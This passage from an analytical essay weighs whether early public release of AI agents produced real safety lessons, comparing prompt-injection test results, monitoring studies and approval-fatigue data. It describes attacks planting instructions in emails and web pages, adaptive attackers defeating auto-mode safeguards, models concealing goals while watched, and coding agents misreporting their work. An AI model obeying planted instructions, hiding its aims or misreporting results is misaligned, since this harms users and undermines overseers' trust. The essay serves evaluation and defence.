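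Both papers allow for limited experiments. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms early enough to limit the damage.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, but it can't undo an expansion. The company also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success. The paper proves that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may expand and changes as evidence comes in. For agents, this would mean basing each increase in users or permissions on evidence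 from the previous stage. The Chrome pilot was fairly close to this in form, but its limit was much weaker than the theorem's because the company set it for itself and didn't state a number.

Developers can also learn from outsiders without a public launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release to limited groups among the choices that can substantially change exposure to risk. For models that can help both attackers and defenders in computer security, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release with early access for defenders alone, which leaves attackers one model generation behind. Early access was the better choice across the range of costs examined. That result is about giving defenders a head start, so it doesn't carry over directly to shopping or email agents.

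Waiting isn't automatically useful either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of operating a model, which adds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how much ability increases. Going slowly adds months of the first danger, and it reduces the second only if safety researchers use the time well and their knowledge still applies to the stronger model. In Li Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the danger. That figure comes from fitting the paper's model to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how long it would actually take.

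### A worked example

The argument can be written as one calculation. Suppose a future disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale. The developer learns enough from releasing a weak agent now to cut the chance of that disaster from 10% to 4%, which reduces expected harm by 60 units. The release causes 5 units of harm immediately. It also speeds rivals up by two months, and each lost month of preparation adds 20 units of expected harm, or 40 in total. The net benefit of the release is 60 − 5 − 40 = 15 units.

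If rivals gain three months instead of two, the result is a loss of 5. The break-even point is 2.75 months, so a mistake of a few weeks about competitors' plans can reverse the answer. Other changes matter as much:

| What changes | Value of lessons | Harm now | Cost of faster rivals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 5 | 40 | +15 |
| Rivals gain three months | 60 | 5 | 60 | −5 |
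| Private testing would have taught half as much anyway | 30 | 5 | 40 | −15 |
| Only 70% of the protection works on stronger models | 42 | 5 | 40 | −3 |
| One of the two months comes back later, at double value | 60 | 5 | 0 | +55 |

The last row uses Christiano's central guesses. If they are right, the harm from faster rivals disappears. If none of the lost time is recovered, the release is only modestly worthwhile, and it becomes a mistake once private testing can supply a quarter of the lessons.

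The immediate harm has less effect on the result. Doubling it from 5 units to 10 would still leave a gain of 10. A release can therefore hurt few users and still be a bad decision because of its effect on competitors.

A developer might misjudge this sum by leaving out the harm of speeding up its rivals. Suppose rivals gain three months, so that the release makes the world worse off by 5 units. A company that cares fully about the disaster and about its users, but ignores that harm, will count a gain of 55 units, even before adding its own revenue. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly conclude that firms adopt a risky technology too soon when they bear only part of the damage.

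None of these numbers is an estimate. They leave out dependence, and they are based on the assumption that extra investment causes harm only by shortening the time available.

### What counts as a lesson

Developers learn something from every release, so a list of things learned proves little. A lesson supports the case for early release only if it meets four conditions:

1. The developer needed the release to learn it.
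2. It came earlier than it otherwise would have.
3. It changed the safeguards.
4. It held for stronger models.

The first condition excludes anything that staff, hired attackers or a small group of outside testers could have found. Anthropic's discovery that a planted email could make Claude delete a user's messages doesn't meet this condition, because Anthropic's own staff found the problem in a test. Operator's false alarm over a meme caption comes closer to meeting it, because it came from the kind of odd, innocent request that testers rarely think of.

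The second condition is about timing. Even if a developer could learn something only from real use, it might have learned it soon enough from a rival's product or a later release. An early release lets the developer learn it sooner, which is valuable only if the developer needed the extra time to prepare for a more dangerous model.

To satisfy the third condition, a developer has to act on a finding by retraining the model, adding a check, restricting a permission or delaying an expansion. Publishing the finding is not enough, and using feedback to make the agent more popular doesn't count. Removing a pointless restriction could count if the developer replaced it with something that works better.

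The fourth condition, which is the hardest to check, is that a newer, more capable model resists new attacks better than earlier models did, and that real use accounts for part of the improvement.

This test is strict and will miss some real lessons, because companies have good reasons to keep details of attacks secret and many useful fixes are too small to announce. If a company published no lesson, that is therefore only weak evidence that it learned nothing. But the companies asked the public to accept a risk in exchange for knowledge, so they should have to show what they learned.

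### Failures that weak systems cannot show

A more basic objection is that the most dangerous failures won't appear in weak systems. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the researcher John Wentworth (2022) observed that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argued that humanity probably survives if this method works for AI safety, and that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where it fails. He therefore thought that people trying to reduce the risk should focus on those worlds.

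Concealment is the clearest case. A strong model might pursue a goal its developer didn't intend, but behave well while it expects someone to be watching. A weak model can't do this convincingly, so releasing one teaches little about how to detect concealment. Fixing visible misbehaviour could even make matters worse, because training a model until the bad behaviour disappears from the developer's records may teach it to avoid getting caught instead of removing the cause. The developer couldn't tell from those records which had happened.

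The forum post *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* partly answers *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. It agrees that experiments on weak systems may not teach people how to control superhuman ones, but points out that every technical plan has this gap, including purely theoretical ones. It recommends taking smaller steps and finding ways to test each stronger system within limits that people can survive. It adds that most of this would require commercial and political competition to ease considerably, which is a difficulty for anyone defending releases that may have intensified that competition.

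*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a more hopeful possibility, in which developers start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

I think the objection is right about concealment, but it only narrows the case for early release. Many agent failures don't involve concealment. Prompt injection, for example, comes from the way an agent receives text, so a stronger model set up the same way is also exposed. Some safeguards also work regardless of the model's motives. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whether the agent is confused, hijacked or scheming. Developers can learn from early use which permissions people need and which approval requests they ignore, and those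 lessons could help contain a deceptive model too.

Private tests of a weak model would also miss concealment, so this is no reason to learn from them instead of from an early release. But the objection does reduce how much any lesson from a weak model can be worth. In the worked example, the release has to remove at least 4.5 percentage points of disaster risk to cover its costs of 45 units. Suppose six of the original ten points come from concealment and early release doesn't reduce them. Then even lessons that removed all of the other four points would save only 40 units, five less than the release costs.

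## Tests of prompt injection before and after release

Prompt injection doesn't require a model to conceal anything, so testers can measure it even in weak agents. They plant an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, give the agent an ordinary task, and count how often it follows the planted instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have published these counts since January 2025, so prompt injection has better data than any other agent risk. The published rates have fallen a great deal, but some of the most impressive are easy to misread, and most of the improvement seems to have come from work that didn't require releasing the agents.

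Attack success rates are mostly measured in one of two ways. Some are the share of attempts that worked, so 5% means one attempt in twenty. Others are the share of scenarios, meaning test tasks with an attack planted in them, in which at least one attempt worked. If 199 attempts at one scenario fail and the 200th works, the rate is 0.5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

### Operator's tests before launch

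OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios, each of which had fooled an earlier version of the model. A program checked the outcomes. Without protections, the model was susceptible to 62% of the scenarios. Written instructions alone lowered this to 47%, and the finished model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures and found only one that seriously worried them, which other safeguards covered.

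A collection of past failures is useful for checking that known vulnerabilities stay fixed, but it can't measure how likely an attack is to succeed in real use. OpenAI chose every scenario because the attack had once succeeded, which raises the measured success rate, and it could not include attacks nobody had thought of yet.

OpenAI also gave Operator a prompt-injection monitor, a separate model that checks the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a possible attack. The company tested it on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. The monitor flagged all but one, a recall of 99%, and Operator resisted the one it missed, which was a borderline case. The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90%. On 13,704 harmless screens from Operator's normal operation, it raised 46 false alarms, or about one for every 300 screens.

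The precision figure doesn't apply to daily use, because precision depends on how common attacks are. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught, and users may learn to click past them. The false alarm over a meme caption that Brundage reported in Operator's first week was probably one of many.

After testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the recall of Operator's prompt injection monitor from 79% to 99% in a single day. A developer can therefore respond very quickly once somebody shows it a weakness. But OpenAI reported this episode in the document it published on launch day, so the testing and the update both happened before Operator had any customers.

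### Claude for Chrome, August and November 2025

Before opening its Chrome pilot in August 2025, Anthropic tested the extension against prompt injection in 123 cases. Jeffrey reported in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, which Willison called catastrophic.

Three months later, Anthropic ran a different and harder test. An attacking program tried and combined many techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate covers only attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic tested four models with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with new safeguards. Haiku is the smallest of these models and Opus the largest.

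| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These results are unusually informative because the test stays the same while the model and the safeguards change separately. The rate fell from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the August safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the November ones. The new safeguards alone cut Sonnet 4's rate to 2.0%, and switching to Opus 4.5 then lowered it to 1.4%, a much smaller gain.

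On the original 123 cases, the August safeguards had appeared to stop about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The table shows that against the November attacker they stopped less than a quarter of such attacks on Sonnet 4 and about a twentieth on Opus 4.5. The people in the pilot had therefore relied on protection that did very little against a persistent attacker. The choice of attacks may make the August safeguards look worse than they were, because techniques known to work probably became known by getting past older defences. If Anthropic also built the new safeguards with those techniques in mind, the test makes the new safeguards look better than they are.

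Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection. An attacker can send the same email to many people at no extra cost. If 1,000 users' agents each read it once and the attack works 1.4% of the time, it will succeed against about 14 users.

### How auto mode works, and the result of zero

By July 2026, Anthropic had a stronger set of protections called auto mode, which combines two layers that act at different moments in the agent loop. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a user might ask Claude to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a hidden order to forward private messages to a stranger.

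1. Claude requests the email, and its text comes back as the result of that action.
2. Before Claude acts on the text, a prompt-injection probe inspects it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction.
3. If the probe misses the order and Claude obeys it, Claude requests an action that would forward the messages.
4. A classifier inspects the requested action and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

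Anthropic tested this arrangement for the system card of Claude Opus 5, using 129 browser environments kept out of the model's training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. Anthropic selected environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the attack worked. The models ran inside Cowork and reasoned at length before acting.

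| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 was far harder to fool than Opus 4.8, which obeyed almost a third of the attacks. With auto mode on, the two were almost the same, with no successful attempts against Opus 5 and one out of 1,290 (0.08%) against Opus 4.8. Opus 5's zero was therefore mostly due to auto mode.

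The table also gives some reason to doubt that newer and stronger models will be safer. Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models, but injections succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, from the middle of the range, was the most robust of the four. Resistance to injection evidently depends a lot on how a developer trains a particular model and doesn't simply rise or fall with ability.

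Cowork's probes always stay on, even when the user turns auto mode off. A user with auto mode off therefore has more protection than the left-hand columns show but less than the right-hand columns show. Anthropic gave no browser figure for probes alone.

### How much a zero can prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attack scenario independently had a 2.3% chance of succeeding, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05.

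The limit should be based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent evidence. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed about 48 attempts in only 11 scenarios, so a scenario with one failure tended to have more, and most scenarios had none. Counting each attempt separately would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23%.

For Opus 4.8, which failed in one scenario, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 3.6%. The test can't show that Opus 5 with auto mode is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

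The test scenarios are not a fair sample of the attacks an agent will meet, though all of this assumes they are. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in 110 environments, using attacks that testers had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied to newer ones. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. This is a reasonable check on whether old attacks still work, but they were built to fool an older model without auto mode, and a criminal who wants to steal from people using auto mode will write an attack designed to get past it.

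In earlier system cards, Anthropic had also reported results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly for rewards. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't running yet when Anthropic published that model's card.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

About a month later, Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher who had hijacked Claude's first computer-use tool in 2024, did what the browser test had not and successfully attacked Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports Rehberger's claim that the attack works 80% of the time. The attack hides the harmful step inside routine work with files, so the agent runs the attacker's code without noticing. Willison called Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field and was uneasy about how much Anthropic trusted auto mode, which it had recently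 made the default in Claude Code.

This doesn't refute the browser result, since a coding agent has different tools and faces different attacks. But both tests used the same pair of protections, and the gap between 0% and 80% comes largely from whether the attacker was targeting them. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) had already found, more generally, that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Anthropic cites that paper in its system cards as a reason to distrust fixed lists of attacks.

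Anthropic's September card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan that learns by trial and error and from human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the latest models. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, and at least once in every scenario. With probes on, it still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, and again at least once in every scenario.

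Both tests used the same model, Opus 5. A developer with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that the model was nearly safe for coding.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful but unrealistic stress test. Shade refined its attacks on the exact scenarios in the test, while real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and they are more likely to be noticed the more they try. This is a fair objection to reading 91% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription, set up a copy of a likely target, and practise on it before approaching a victim.

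The Shade results also bear on Anthropic's claim that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two layers independently. With each layer missing one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get through both if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten would if they missed the same attacks. The published tests don't measure how often the probe and the action classifier miss the same attacks, but they allow a similar comparison between the probe and the model. Probes stopped about 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5, so most of that attacker's successes against Sonnet 5 also got past the probes. An attack that looks like ordinary work, as Rehberger's did, could plausibly get past an action classifier too.

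Other companies' released agents had similar problems. In August 2025, the week before Anthropic's Chrome pilot began, researchers at the browser company Brave used malicious Reddit posts to manipulate Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Jeffrey, they got into users' Gmail accounts and triggered unauthorized password recoveries.

### Why the figures don't form a curve

Putting the headline numbers in order of date shows how little they have in common.

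| Date | Agent | Test | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 old failures | Scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases | Test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Program combining known techniques | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts | Breaches by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
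| July 2026 | Opus 5, browser | 129 environments | Attempts | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5, coding | 40 scenarios, stronger Shade attacker | Attempts | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, browser | 110 environments | Attempts | 2.64% | 0% |

The results in the last column alternate between worse and perfect because the attackers, tasks and units changed, so they don't show a trend in how well Anthropic's agents resisted prompt injection.

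The February figures come from VentureBeat, which reported that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. More than a fifth of the scenarios remained unbroken after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. Some scenarios were easy to break while in others every attempt failed, so neither figure is much use without the other. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

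Attack success rates can change even when the model and the name of the test stay the same. On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% of the time in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Shade's original coding attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September.

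Anthropic traced most of the gap between models on the September coding test to one of its safeguards. Fable has a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has a similar fallback. Many prompt injections in coding tasks look like hacking, so they trigger the classifier, and Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to them. In that test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Fable 5.1 passed to Opus 4.8 and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

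A safeguard meant to stop criminals from using the agent had therefore made it easier for them to hijack. The September card was the first in which Anthropic ran these tests with the fallback included, as users would experience it. In the browser test, about 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. All 29 were in low-severity scenarios, and auto mode stopped every one. On Gray Swan's own benchmark, however, attack success rates were equally low whichever model answered.

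Some tests also contained ordinary mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that a default setting had let the newer Claude models think in runs labelled "without thinking". The figure for Opus 5 on computer use without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, with the setting corrected, though by then the test also included the fallback.

Results for later models follow the same trend but are not conclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it worked through a graphical interface.

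Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, still passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. It blocks about 60% fewer such requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The older model should therefore handle fewer sessions, which should mean fewer successful injections, though this is inferred from the design rather than tested.

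### Comparing developers

The most useful comparison across companies comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. It grew out of public contests in which people tried to hijack leading models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the results of one contest. For the July version, Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, in 28 scenarios involving harm that is hard to undo, such as stolen data or unwanted payments.

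Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. In September's larger version of the test, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2%, while most models from other companies scored between 24% and 53%.

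Anthropic published these comparisons, in which its models do very well, but Gray Swan ran the tests. It tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection and other companies' models as the public gets them, possibly with extra safeguards, which should have favoured Anthropic's rivals. But a model that contestants attacked directly tends to do worse, because some of the attacks fit its particular weaknesses, and this worked against the rivals. By September, Gray Swan's results in the card left out models that had been targets in the contests. The gap between Claude and the rest is too large for these details to explain, though its exact size isn't reliable.

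OpenAI's own tests rank the three models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark, with Luna the strongest instead of the weakest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for attacks hidden in content the agent reads: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. That figure matters little to an agent's owner, because the danger comes from strangers' web pages and emails.

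In December 2025, while it was still offering the Atlas browser, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder compared this with Opus 5's zero in July 2026 and called the newer result a big deal, but noted that the zero applied only to Anthropic's own software and the 129 test scenarios.

OpenAI's view has held up. A score of zero on 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a permanent problem, and Rehberger's attack and Shade's 91% followed within months. But attacks now take more work. In early 2025, a list of known tricks still worked on the finished Operator model almost a quarter of the time. By late 2026, attackers needed either a trained program with many attempts or an expert who had studied the product. This helps ordinary users a lot, since most of them will never be worth an expert's time. The benefit is smaller for a bank or a government, and smaller still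 if attackers can share or sell what an expert finds.

### Where the improvement came from

Little of the improvement traces to attacks or mistakes that developers first saw in real use. Operator's published gains all came before launch, from red-teaming and from failures in older versions.

The Chrome pilot is a fairer test of what a developer can learn from a release, because Anthropic began it partly to learn how attacks look in practice. The safeguards improved about fivefold in the three months after the pilot opened. In November, Anthropic attributed the progress to three kinds of work. It had trained Claude by reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web pages, rewarding the model for refusing to follow them. It had improved the classifiers and the way Claude responds when one detects an attack. It had also expanded its use of human experts, whom it credits with finding creative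 attacks that automated systems miss. Anthropic did not describe any attack that it had first seen in the pilot.

Neither the simulated training nor the experts' work required customers, but the classifiers could have benefited from the pilot. A classifier that scans everything an agent reads must avoid flagging millions of harmless pages, and real users supply stranger harmless pages than any test team would invent. Learning from those pages could reduce false alarms, which would let a developer make the classifier stricter and catch more attacks. An attack success rate would hide this benefit, and Anthropic published no false-alarm rates alongside its November results, so outsiders can't tell whether it happened.

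Like the earlier work, the later work required access to a model but didn't require the public to be using it for email and shopping. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding successful attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models in test scenarios. The browser attacks came from professionals, and the benchmark's attacks came from contestants.

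Release clearly helped by letting researchers whom the developer hadn't chosen study the agents. Rehberger could study auto mode because it was on sale, and Brave's researchers could study a competitor's browser without asking permission. A developer could probably learn most of the same things by giving such researchers private access, but it would have to know whom to invite, and it could ask them to keep their findings private. Products also create demand for testing. In 2026, Gray Swan, two governments' institutes and several rival companies built a shared benchmark for agents, which they might not have done if nobody could buy the agents.

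On the published evidence, simulated training, better classifiers and invited attackers produced most of the measured gain, and pilot data may have helped the classifiers by an unknown amount. Most of these lessons would not have required a release. Anthropic published the worst result, the stronger Shade attacker's 91% success rate against Opus 5, about two months after the model's system card, when customers were already using the model. The test did not depend on those customers, so longer private testing could have produced the same result before release.

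## What monitoring of real use showed

The lessons most likely to have required a release are about what customers ask an agent to do and how closely they watch it. Anthropic has published far more on these subjects than OpenAI has. Its most useful finding was that people approve almost every action an agent asks to take.

### The first computer-use customers

In February 2025, four months after Anthropic released computer use, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described how the company watched for misuse. The usual method is to train a classifier that scores each exchange between a user and the model for harm. This fails when each exchange looks innocent but together they are harmful.

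One example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing a web page or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that sees only one exchange has to pass both users or flag both. The difference shows up only in the user's whole record, which for a click farm might include hundreds of clicks on advertisements.

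Classifiers also tend to catch only the kinds of harm that their developers trained them to find. Anthropic expected computer use to produce some harms that nobody had listed, and having staff read all the remaining traffic would have been impractical and bad for privacy. Its solution, hierarchical summarization, has four steps:

1. A model summarises each exchange, recording what the user wanted and what happened in the world as a result. This shrinks a long series of screenshots and text to a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
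2. The model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing the exchanges that best represent it.
3. The model assigns the report to a harm tier, using written guidance and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag anything plainly harmful that the guidance doesn't mention.
4. Staff read the reports that look worst, check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and warn or ban the user if they confirm a violation.

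To test the first step, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges, which came from red-teaming and from customers. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These scores measure how faithfully the model summarises, not how much of the harm the whole system catches. Sumers and colleagues also compared the system's harm ratings with human judgments, but published no figures for that comparison.

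Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour reported was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This supports Anthropic's prediction that the stakes were low in October 2024, but only weakly, because an agent that failed most tasks on OSWorld was also of little use to criminals, and Anthropic later found far more serious misuse of its coding agent. Spam was one of the harms Anthropic had named at launch. The release showed that real users were doing little worse than spam, which no private test could have shown.

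The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its guidance had not listed. Sumers and colleagues didn't identify who made these attempts. If spam was the worst behaviour outside testing, the attempts presumably came from testers, since buying explosive ingredients is much worse than posting spam. In that case, Anthropic didn't need customers to learn that its monitor catches unlisted harms.

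The monitoring method may have been more useful than these early findings. Anthropic was already extending it to advanced hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where missing a pattern could have much worse consequences. Computer use gave the company a reason to build the system and a chance to test it on real traffic while most of that traffic was harmless.

### How much freedom users gave Claude Code

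A year later, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to find out how people supervise agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. For agents that other companies build on Claude, they could see only individual actions, and they analysed a sample of about a million.

The median turn in Claude Code, meaning the work Claude does between a user's message and the moment it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thought it partly reflected users' growing trust and ambition.

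People also changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

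That reading is plausible but a little generous. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons Anthropic listed, though some of the corrections may have done that.

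The agents built by other companies give more cause for concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent had the most room to go wrong. Across all tasks, the figure was 73%. This is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

In a sample of a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest groups of actions involved stealing passwords or planting hidden ways to copy private keys. Anthropic believed many of these were security tests but couldn't tell which ones.

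Anthropic wrote that many of its findings "cannot be observed through pre-deployment testing alone", and this is mostly right. It could have learned some of them from its own employees' use. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people who work at an AI company are unusual users, and studying them can't show what thousands of other businesses will connect an agent to.

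The study recommended against rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. This conclusion suits a company that sells agents able to work alone. Later evidence supports it, but most of it also came from companies selling agents.

### What outsiders found in public coding sessions

Researchers outside the companies have studied coding agents through logs that programmers chose to make public. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

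Results from the public sessions contradict one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings. Anthropic had reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and presented this as a sign that Claude limits its own independence when it is unsure. In the public sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it was writing.

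The two groups of users were different, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic may also have counted more kinds of pause, since its list of reasons includes asking for a missing password and offering a choice of approaches. Other researchers can examine the Stanford data, but not Anthropic's.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. These users were paying attention, but they didn't catch everything. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the programmer finally saved to the project. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the person wrote everything.

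A scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could get in, and the projects in each group may have differed in other ways. Earlier laboratory studies had already shown that AI models can write insecure code, so a release wasn't needed to discover that. Monitoring real sessions added an estimate of how much worse the problem is when people leave the coding to the agent. A system that looks for misuse would miss this kind of harm, because neither the user nor the agent is trying to do anything wrong.

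*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier version of the Stanford collection. It found 16,118 cases in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by declaring success too early. A case could belong to more than one group. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but these two kinds made up a growing share of those that remained.

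About 90% of the cases wasted the programmer's effort and reduced their trust in the agent rather than causing irreversible damage. This agrees with the developers' view that most agent failures are minor, but the figure is uncertain. An AI model rated the severity of each case, and when two researchers checked a sample, the model matched their agreed answer only 64% of the time. The method also detects only problems that somebody noticed. If an agent falsely reported that its tests had passed and the programmer believed it, the session would look like a success.

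Both studies relied on logs published by members of the public, who could only produce them once the agents had been released. The studies would have been possible even if the developer had not promised to learn anything from the release.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped looking closely at what they were approving. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

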